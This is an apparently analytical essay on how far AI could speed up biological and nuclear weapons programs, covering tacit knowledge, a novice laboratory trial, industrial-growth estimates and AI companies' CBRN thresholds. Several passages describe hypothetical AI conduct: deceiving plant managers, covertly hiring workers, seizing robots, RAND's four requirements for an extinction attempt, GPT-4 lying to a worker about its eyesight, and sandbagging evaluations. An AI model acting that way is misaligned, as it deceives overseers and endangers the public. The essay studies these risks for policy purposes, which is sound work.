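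### Tacit knowledge in biology

Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, has made a similar argument about biology. According to Angeli Patel's account of one of her talks, Vogel believes that analysts concentrate on written knowledge and the end products of a technology, and forget the practical skill needed to use them. Her cases in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) include the Soviet anthrax program, two experiments in building genomes, and the mobile weapons laboratories that American intelligence believed Iraq had before the 2003 war, but that investigators did not find.

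Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose work on the Soviet program treats organization as the central problem, applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She writes that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would remove the need for expertise, and that AI is the latest such technology. She puts the delay at the Soviet plant in Stepnogorsk at five years. Even after a team from the original site came to help, the staff needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to their plant.

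In her account, some skills belong to individuals, others belong to a team that has worked together, and others lie in an organization's habits. A language model might supply some of what an individual knows, but it can't supply the skills that a team shares. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to test its advice in the laboratory. It is unclear how much of those three years such help would have saved, because the Soviet staff had nothing like it.

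### The case that AI weakens the barrier

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier gives a false sense of security. In an earlier draft, they said more bluntly that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" weapons development requires such knowledge. They point to a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training in chemistry. They also conversed with three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recreating a known virus. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise says that language models can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge".

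The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can do without a teacher, but he may still have acquired practical skill through trial and error, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect. This is also only one success, and he worked with chemicals, which don't have to be kept alive. The conversations with AI models show that the models' written advice could be accurate, but not that a reader could follow it at a laboratory bench. A large experiment has since tested whether readers could.

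### A laboratory trial with novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks modeled on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

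The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| What experts and forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the core tasks could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent probability of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

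The participants' behavior gives some support to the tacit knowledge thesis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a written answer can't. The AI group's opinion of the models fell during the study, while the other group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. But skill can't explain everything, because on one task the models often got ordinary written knowledge wrong.

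One result counts against the thesis. More than half of the internet group succeeded in growing cells without a mentor or AI, though the organizers had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

The trial is a limited guide to weapons research. Each participant had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, less than a tenth of a scientist-year. The organizers provided the building, equipment and materials, and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of two funders, though neither had authority over the design. AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, and no comparable trial has used the 2026 models. Most importantly, every task had a known answer, and the participants were beginners.

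### Tests of virology troubleshooting

AI looks much more capable on written tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, contains 322 questions, many with images, about problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to suit their specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts on the questions each had answered.

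The participants in the laboratory trial could use models including o3, which outscored most experts at troubleshooting, but they still rarely finished the work. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts wrote the troubleshooting questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognize a wrong answer.

An expert could make better use of the same advice than a novice, so the test may be more relevant to a skilled team. But it measures how well a model explains a failure that someone has already observed and described, using questions whose answers other virologists agree on. In new research, the failure may be one that nobody has seen before.

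### Laboratories with AI planners

Several projects have connected AI to laboratory work. In *The Virtual Lab* (Swanson et al., 2025), a group of AI agents designed 92 small proteins to bind to the virus that causes Covid-19. Human scientists made and tested them, and two showed promising improvements against recent variants. The agents contributed to new research, but the study had no comparison group, so we cannot tell how much time they saved.

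Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues described in 2025, helps show which parts of research AI can speed up. Microbiologists at Imperial College London asked it about a question they had worked on for around a decade. Within two days, it produced a leading hypothesis that matched their unpublished answer, though their earlier papers contained part of that answer. The decade included the experiments that showed the answer was right, and someone starting with only the AI's hypothesis would still have had to test it experimentally.

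Robots can take over some of the physical work too. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory, which ran more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds and cut the cost of producing a particular protein by 40 percent. People still handled materials and improved the procedures. The equipment saved time by testing about 6,000 combinations per round. The task was ideal for a machine because it had a known method, a number to improve and a quick measurement. Extending this approach to a problem without an agreed measure of success would be much harder.

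Automated laboratories can also misread their results. In 2023 a laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists who reexamined the data concluded that none of the materials was new.

### Expert teams and new research

None of these studies measures how much AI would speed up a long, new research project by an expert laboratory team. The novice trial is not a reliable guide, because AI could help experts more or less than it helps novices. Experts can ask better questions and notice bad advice, which would make AI more useful to them, but they also already know much of what the models could tell them. Brent and McKelvey argue that current benchmarks overlook the help AI can give to skilled people, but their own evidence consists of conversations rather than laboratory results.

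A direct test would give expert teams unsolved problems and give AI to a randomly chosen half of them. Forty teams of five scientists working for a year would use 200 scientist-years, at least a sixth of what Los Alamos used during the war. Many teams might finish nothing, just as only nine of 153 novices completed the core tasks. Evidence will therefore probably keep coming from demonstrations, in which scientists choose problems that suit the AI and have little reason to publish failures.

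## Materials, plants and detection

Anyone with an AI that can do research can run another copy by paying for more computing, but a second enrichment plant takes about as long to build as the first and needs its own site, power supply and raw material. Copies of the AI could help design the plant and take over planning and supervision, including ordering parts and scheduling builders. Most of the labor would remain, because people or machines would still have to pour the concrete, handle the material and repair what breaks.

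The atomic bomb is the extreme case. Wellerstein repeats a story that the physicist Niels Bohr, on seeing Los Alamos, reminded a colleague of his prediction that a bomb "couldn't be done without turning the whole country into a factory." According to records that Wellerstein cites, Oak Ridge used about 0.9 percent of the electricity produced in the United States, far less than the seventh that is popularly claimed. That was still a remarkable amount for one site, and no calculation could have replaced the electricity.

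Research can reduce how much production each weapon needs. After the Trinity test, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium meant for the first uranium bomb into several implosion bombs. Groves refused because the change would have taken time. Even the more efficient design would still have needed uranium produced at Oak Ridge.

### How much of the effort went into plant

About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants that made fissile material, and only 1 to 3 percent of its labor went to research. The Soviet atomic program was similar. American intelligence estimated that more than three quarters of the people in the program were mining uranium in 1950.

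Nobody has published a comparable division between laboratories and factories for the Soviet biological program. Judging from staff figures, 6,200 to 14,600 of its 65,000 people, or 10 to 22 percent, were researchers. That is at least three times the share in either atomic program, though the figures are for a single peak year. Factories still mattered, since Gorbachev's 1987 plan included two new ones.

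Because of this difference, a headcount misleads in opposite directions for the two kinds of weapon. The Manhattan Project's peak workforce of 125,000 greatly overstates the size of its research effort. But counting only its 3,000 scientist-years of research underestimates the obstacle, because a group whose AI did all of that research would still need about 173,000 person-years of other work, as well as sites and uranium.

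A biological weapons program's budget can understate its research, and its staff total can overstate the production a new weapon would require. The American program had a small wartime budget, but over its whole life it probably used more research labor than the Manhattan Project. Many of the Soviet program's staff kept factories ready to supply a war between superpowers. A group that wanted to cause an epidemic would not need a stockpile on that scale, because a contagious microbe multiplies in the people it infects. This doesn't apply to microbes that don't spread from person to person.

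Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), from Los Alamos, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that dangerous technologies have usually required a lot of talent, materials or time, and that AI reduces the need for each. Their examples are persuasion, faked video and early signs of help with pathogens, which support the claim about talent and time much better than the claim about materials, since none involves a large plant. They see no sign so far that AI lets individuals or small groups threaten a society's survival.

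### Where an AI could get physical work

An AI would have the least to do if it worked with a state or company that already has plants. If the leaders wanted the weapon, the AI would only have to give good advice. An AI with its own aims would have to deceive or persuade the managers, and keep doing so while engineers, accountants and safety inspectors checked the work.

Taking over a plant's computers would not be enough to run it, because a plant also needs raw material, constant maintenance and a staff who either approve of the product or don't know what it is. Wrecking machines is much easier. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, probably wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant.

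An AI could also hire people, as Carl Shulman suggested. It would need money, a believable employer and a way to judge work it could not see. People will often do a job without knowing its purpose. Most workers at Oak Ridge learned only after Hiroshima what they had been making. But some managers there did know, and they had the government's support.

The evidence that AI systems can manage people is thin. In a test before its release in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked an online worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs, and claimed to have poor eyesight. Running an organization for years is a very different task. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, even Binder (2026), who expects AI to transform the economy, compares watching Anthropic's Claude run a small store to watching a child with a lemonade stand. A manager who communicates only in text would also struggle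 to tell whether an experiment failed because the plan was wrong or because the worker lacked practical skill.

If the AI controlled enough robots that could do the work, it would not need to persuade anyone. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If each robot were as capable as a person and worked around the clock, 4.4 times a person's hours, matching the Manhattan Project's peak workforce would take about 28,000 robots, nearly two years of production at the 2025 rate. But most of today's humanoids can do little useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing.

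RAND warns policymakers that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it adds that existing security practices could reduce the risk if companies applied them properly. A software update also can't give a robot hands it wasn't built with. The largest group of robots in Denain and Rivière's count for 2025 is 33 million wheeled machines, most of them vacuum cleaners.

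### RAND's study of human extinction

In 2025 three RAND researchers, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, published a study of whether an AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would have a motive to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

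- Nuclear war: the team concluded that even all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread.
- Disease: it judged extinction plausible but very hard to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves.
- Climate change: carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred million tons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get them manufactured without international monitors stopping it.

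The team drew four requirements from these cases. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. The team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

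The last requirement applies because the study asks about extinction. An AI that used a new weapon to kill millions would not have to maintain its own power stations afterwards, so the study's standard is higher than most catastrophes would require. However, control of physical systems and help from humans matter for almost any weapon. The three cases also differ greatly in how much new production they need. The warheads already exist, so the AI would need access to them rather than a factory, but it would need an industry to produce the gases.

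The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, rejects the study's conclusion in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that the researchers considered only three threats, and that an AI much more intelligent than them could find others. It also disputes the study's view that spreading a disease everywhere would require capable robots, since an AI could steal money and hire people instead. Its main argument is that an AI could first take control and then cause extinction at any speed. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the population.

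The Dutch example shows that an attacker can win without killing many people, but not that it can win with little equipment, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already occupied much of the country and had a large arms industry behind it. The point about hiring is stronger, because the study treats robots as necessary for a task that people have always been able to do. Whether an AI could get enough people to do it, knowingly or not, depends more on persuasion and secrecy than on machinery.

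### Could industry grow very fast?

All this assumes that factories and robots remain about as scarce as they are now. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could end this scarcity through what they call an industrial explosion. Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If robots could do almost all skilled physical work, factories could build the machines, robots and power plants for more factories, which could then do the same.

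Their simplest example assumes that automated factories can build copies of themselves in two years, and that three quarters of them are doing so at any time. More generally, if copying takes τ years and a share s of capacity goes into copying, the number of factories doubles every

τ × ln 2 / ln(1 + s) years.

With τ = 2 and s = 0.75, this gives a doubling time of 2.5 years. If only a fifth of capacity went into copying, it would be 7.6 years, so the doubling time depends as much on how much people choose to consume as on how fast factories can build.

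They get a shorter time by estimating how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that works five times the hours of someone earning $50,000 a year would produce $250,000 worth of labor a year and cost perhaps $25,000 a year to run, so it would pay for itself in about six months. They base the eventual peak on fruit flies, which can double their mass in less than a week. This suggests that complicated machines might one day reproduce as quickly, although new factories would need planning permission.

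In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories copy themselves about once a year. In the third, microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

Binder starts from official US tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He adds the cost of replacing every worker with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which the system could grow by reinvesting its output.

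| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | 2.5 years | Three quarters of capacity builds more factories |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robots | about 6 months | Owners reinvest all the earnings |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot factories | about 1 year | Today's physical technology |
| Binder, whole economy | about 1 year, or under 2 with construction delays | Production methods of 2017, everything reinvested |
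| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | The rest goes to consumers |
| Peak rates, from biology | days or weeks | Machines that reproduce like small organisms |

The estimates based on current technology are fairly close to each other, but they share the assumption that machines can do all the necessary work. They also describe an economy that is already automated. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time, even if suitable AI arrived today.

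According to Denain and Rivière, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of precision gears would currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. They assume human managers and largely leave out robots that build robots, so growth could be faster later.

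Binder answers several other objections. If one task in twenty still needed people, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to that task. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so higher mineral prices would barely slow growth. Regulation might delay the change, but a country that refused the robots would fall behind one that accepted them. He is more convincing on minerals than on workers, who would have to retrain and might not want to move. His tables also can't show how long it takes to get a new plant working properly. At Stepnogorsk it took several years.

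A large state wouldn't need an industrial explosion to build a weapon on the scale of the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2012 dollars, which several governments could spend today. Fast growth would matter more to an AI or a small group that had to build its own industry. Suppose it began with $10 million worth of automated factories and wanted $30 billion worth. That is a 3,000-fold increase, or between 11 and 12 doublings:

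- Doubling every 2.5 years: 29 years.
- Doubling every year: about 12 years.
- Doubling every week: about 12 weeks.

The two slower cases are probably too optimistic, because they use growth rates from economies that contain every industry. A small group of factories could not make its own computer chips, steel and electricity, so it would have to buy them from suppliers who might ask what they were for. Hidden growth would be a serious route to large plants only in the fastest case, which requires machines that nobody knows how to build.

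### What outsiders can see

Large nuclear sites are hard to hide because they need big buildings, a lot of power and materials that governments monitor. Workers have to live nearby, and some processes release traces that instruments can detect from a distance. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Germany and Japan, but satellites did not exist then, and Soviet spies learned of it anyway.

Satellites have not made detection quick or certain. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, while it was still under construction, and Western governments exposed a second one inside a mountain in 2009. Syria spent several years building a reactor before Israel bombed it in 2007. After the 1991 war, inspectors in Iraq found a much larger program than foreign governments had known about. In each case outsiders discovered the work before it had produced a bomb, partly because the plants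 took so long to build. This list omits any nuclear program that nobody has discovered, so the real record may be worse.

Biopreparat's buildings were in plain view, but its civilian cover made it much harder to recognize as a weapons program. The Sverdlovsk outbreak raised strong suspicions, yet Western governments learned the program's real extent only when Vladimir Pasechnik defected, about sixteen years after Biopreparat began. The law contributed to this delay, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate like the IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear material in most countries.

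Looking harder for biological programs would also produce false alarms, because legitimate laboratories use much of the same equipment. In 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that it said was making an ingredient for chemical weapons. Many experts later doubted the evidence. If a country had 10,000 ordinary laboratories and one that made weapons, inspectors using a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the ordinary ones would get about 100 false alarms for one real case.

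A program that needs few industrial facilities therefore depends mainly on its people to stay secret. Replacing scientists with AI could reduce both the number of potential informers and the cost of salaries. If each person who understood the program's purpose had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a program with 1,000 such people would have a 63 percent chance of exposure each year. With 50 people, the chance would be 5 percent.

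But an AI workforce leaves its own evidence. The 30,000 copies in the earlier example would cost about $38 million a day at OpenAI's prices, and the company selling that much computing could notice what its customer was doing. A group running its own copy of an openly available model would avoid that scrutiny but would have to get the computers itself. Generous and colleagues doubt that controls on AI models can do much, because safeguards often fail and open models are not far behind the best commercial ones. They suggest stronger efforts to stop suspicious programs, and a distributed system for producing medical countermeasures quickly, which would help even if nobody noticed a program in time.

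## State programs and expert teams in AI developers' danger thresholds

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for deciding when a model could give dangerous help with weapons. As Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains, a company applies stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Some thresholds define the danger by who would receive the help, and for most of 2025 one of them named state weapons programs.

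### From state programs to expert teams

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold called CBRN-4, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reached this threshold if it could substantially uplift the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Anthropic's examples of such uplift were designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers. An evaluator could in principle express acceleration in years or scientist-years.

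CBRN-4 disappeared when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, defines them as follows:

- CB-1, known weapons: the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
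- CB-2, novel weapons: the model could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. With its help, a well-resourced team could do everything from design to use without recruiting a world-leading specialist.

Footnotes make CB-2 more specific. The team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities, and there might be a few hundred suitable specialists in the world. The weapon must be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of Covid-19. Evaluators are supposed to compare the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023.

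The February version of CB-2 covered help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company documents. Anthropic revised the threshold in May and, according to ConductAtlas, called the change a clarification. Read literally, the new test is harder to meet, because a model can help experts a great deal without being able to replace one.

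Anthropic has also changed what it would do if a model crossed the threshold. In 2025 it expected CBRN-4 to require a new, stricter set of safeguards. Under its current policy, if a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses and warn policymakers about the most worrying threats. It recommends that the whole industry go further and secure models well enough to stop well-resourced thieves from stealing them, but says it can't commit to this alone.

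### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. It can become Critical in either of two ways:

- It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new member of the most dangerous class of biological agents on the American government's list.
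- If someone connected it to tools and equipment, it could carry out the whole process of engineering or making a biological threat without human intervention.

OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it promises to sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well. In May 2026, OpenAI said this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

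The nearest equivalent at Google DeepMind is a single CBRN level in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches that level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The first version, in 2024, had a separate level for helping experts develop novel biological threats.

None of these weapons thresholds now mentions state programs. Anthropic's two current thresholds and OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry also leave out nuclear weapons, which have the best records of the labor involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal requirements, still has risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a whole.

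### How the companies decide

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports the usual mixture of tests for Claude Opus 4. They included knowledge questions, virology tasks, computational biology tasks and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge what they receive. There was also an uplift trial, in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon with or without the model. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The score measures the quality of a written plan, so it can't be converted into saved labor. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping novices, and released it with the stricter safeguards.

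Since October 2024, Anthropic has used an overall argument, rather than tests specified in advance, to judge whether a model is far enough below a threshold. Its staff draft the risk assessment and collect internal criticism, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can repeat on many models, then uses slower ones, such as expert red-teaming, when the results justify them. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and senior management makes the final decision. Google DeepMind sets a warning level below its threshold, and models that reach this level get closer examination.

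### The 2026 system cards

In June 2026 Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. The company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic had revised that threshold two weeks earlier. Under the February wording, which was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, the same finding would have been harder to reconcile with a judgment that the model was below the threshold.

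Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again concluded that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, a judgment the company held "with some uncertainty". Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version.

The newest figures come from the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), which Anthropic released on 9 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its results at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth metals. Anthropic probably chose these subjects as safer substitutes for weapons work.

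| Result for Mythos 5.2 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Bacteriophage participants who said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who said the same | 14 of 16 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without it | 15 working days |
| Same estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September | 8.4 working days |
| Highest feasibility score any report has received so far | 3 out of 10 |

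The low feasibility scores matter most for CB-2, because a team that relied on the model in place of a specialist would need plans that work. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only superficially relevant research and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. It considered the model highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis. These strengths and weaknesses fit a hardworking assistant better than a world-leading specialist. Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2, and Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company's assessments, agreed.

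### Measuring the time saved

The graders' estimate is the closest any of these thresholds has come to a count of saved labor. If it refers to the work of one person, the arithmetic is simple:

- Time with the model: 16 hours, or 2 working days.
- Time without it: 15 working days.
- Saving: 13 working days, or about 0.05 scientist-years at 250 working days a year.

The lowest estimate for mirror bacteria was 1,250 scientist-years, about 24,000 times this saving. The saving can't simply be multiplied to fit a whole weapons program, because a two-day desk exercise includes only some of the work. Suppose reading and computational analysis made up a fifth of the research, and AI let people do that part 7.5 times as fast, as in the exercise. A program of 3,000 scientist-years would then save about 520 of them, or 17 percent. The true share is unknown, and saving time on a plan that scores 3 out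 of 10 for feasibility may be worth little.

The estimate also depends on the graders' opinion of how long the work would have taken without the model. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days in less than two months could mean that the model saved more time, or that participants handed in longer reports. A more reliable test would time a second group doing the same task without AI.

Anthropic has a threshold for the pace of a whole research program. A model reaches it if it could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. The policy gives four examples of such fields, including weapons development. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess. It would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or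 if AI had roughly doubled the rate of progress in AI research and seemed likely to speed it up further. Nobody has published a similar test for weapons research, where doubling the pace would mean finishing a program in half the time.

### Helping a team and acting alone

All the weapons thresholds assume that somebody else provides part of the program.

| Threshold | What is already in place | What the AI must add |
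|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CBRN-4 (2025) | A state program with expert teams | Substantial uplift, such as faster work |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The expertise of a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI's Critical, first test | An expert | Enough help to develop a novel threat |
| OpenAI's Critical, second test | Tools and equipment | All the engineering or production |
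| Google DeepMind's CBRN level | Low to medium resources | Enough help to add severe expected harm |
| None (an AI acting alone) | Nothing | The whole program, including money, staff and sites |

The difference makes the thresholds cautious for an AI acting alone. A model that can't replace one specialist on a team that has everything else can't run the whole program without the team. A model that crosses CB-2 might still be unable to rent a laboratory, keep its purpose secret or tell why an experiment failed, so the company would get a warning well before the model could develop a biological weapon by itself.

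This reassurance depends on the model showing its full ability in tests, and an AI with its own aims would have a reason to underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI puts sandbagging and autonomous replication (an AI's ability to copy itself and keep running without people) in a category of risks that it doesn't yet understand or measure well. OpenAI's thresholds are therefore least developed for the abilities that an AI acting alone would need most.

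A large state program, by contrast, may already employ the kind of specialists CB-2 refers to, and it has thousands of ordinary researchers whom AI could make faster. If AI doubled the output of every one of them, a program that needed 3,000 scientist-years would need 1,500. The model would have crossed CBRN-4, which covered acceleration, but it could remain below CB-2 because it would not have replaced a single world-leading specialist. A model found to be below CB-2 could therefore still greatly help a state's weapons program.

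CB-2 also implies a much smaller effort than any of the historical programs that produced a weapon. At $200,000 to $400,000 per researcher a year, the assumption used for mirror bacteria, $5 million would pay for 12 to 25 scientist-years. A team that size could not develop a weapon that needed thousands of scientist-years unless the AI did nearly all of the research as well as supplying one person's expertise. Either Anthropic has in mind novel weapons that need far less labor, perhaps because they modify something known, or the AI would have to do much more than the threshold suggests.

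Anthropic's September card calls rare expert talent the limiting factor in developing novel weapons, which agrees with Ord's view of the atomic bomb. But the Soviet biological program had plenty of scientists. If its main obstacles were organization and laboratory skill, a team that got the specialist knowledge it lacked from an AI could still fail.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The concern about trained users applies to these scientists, who already have some of the skills that the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial lacked.

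### Vague lines and companies that judge themselves

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's decisions about its thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes". The company collects a lot of data, sees that the new model scores somewhat higher than the last, and then decides whether the increase is enough. He wants it to say what number would have triggered CB-2. He thinks most of the decisions have been good, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The threshold's wording makes this hard to fix, since there is no agreed test for "functionally substitute" or for the earlier phrase, "substantially uplift".

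Anthropic admits it can't say in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It replaced fixed tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. These are fair reasons for flexible testing, but the company could still publish, before each test, the result that would change its mind. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helped devise such policies in 2023, says one of their original goals was to push companies to work urgently on safeguards. A rough threshold can create that urgency even if it measures danger poorly.

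The second complaint is that the companies assess themselves. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research organization GovAI welcomes the regular Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) describes how, that August, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The disclosure speaks well of the reports, but nobody outside the company was in a position to find the gap first.

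Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. Crossing the CB-2 threshold alone would not require a review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for one at any time. An annual outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

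Anthropic has responded to this criticism by asking for regulation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei called for laws requiring independent tests and audits, with evaluators working inside the companies and regulators able to block a model. These evaluators could check the evidence behind a verdict on CB-2, but they would still have to decide what counts as replacing a specialist. Unless the threshold changes, nobody would ask them how many scientist-years the model could save a state.
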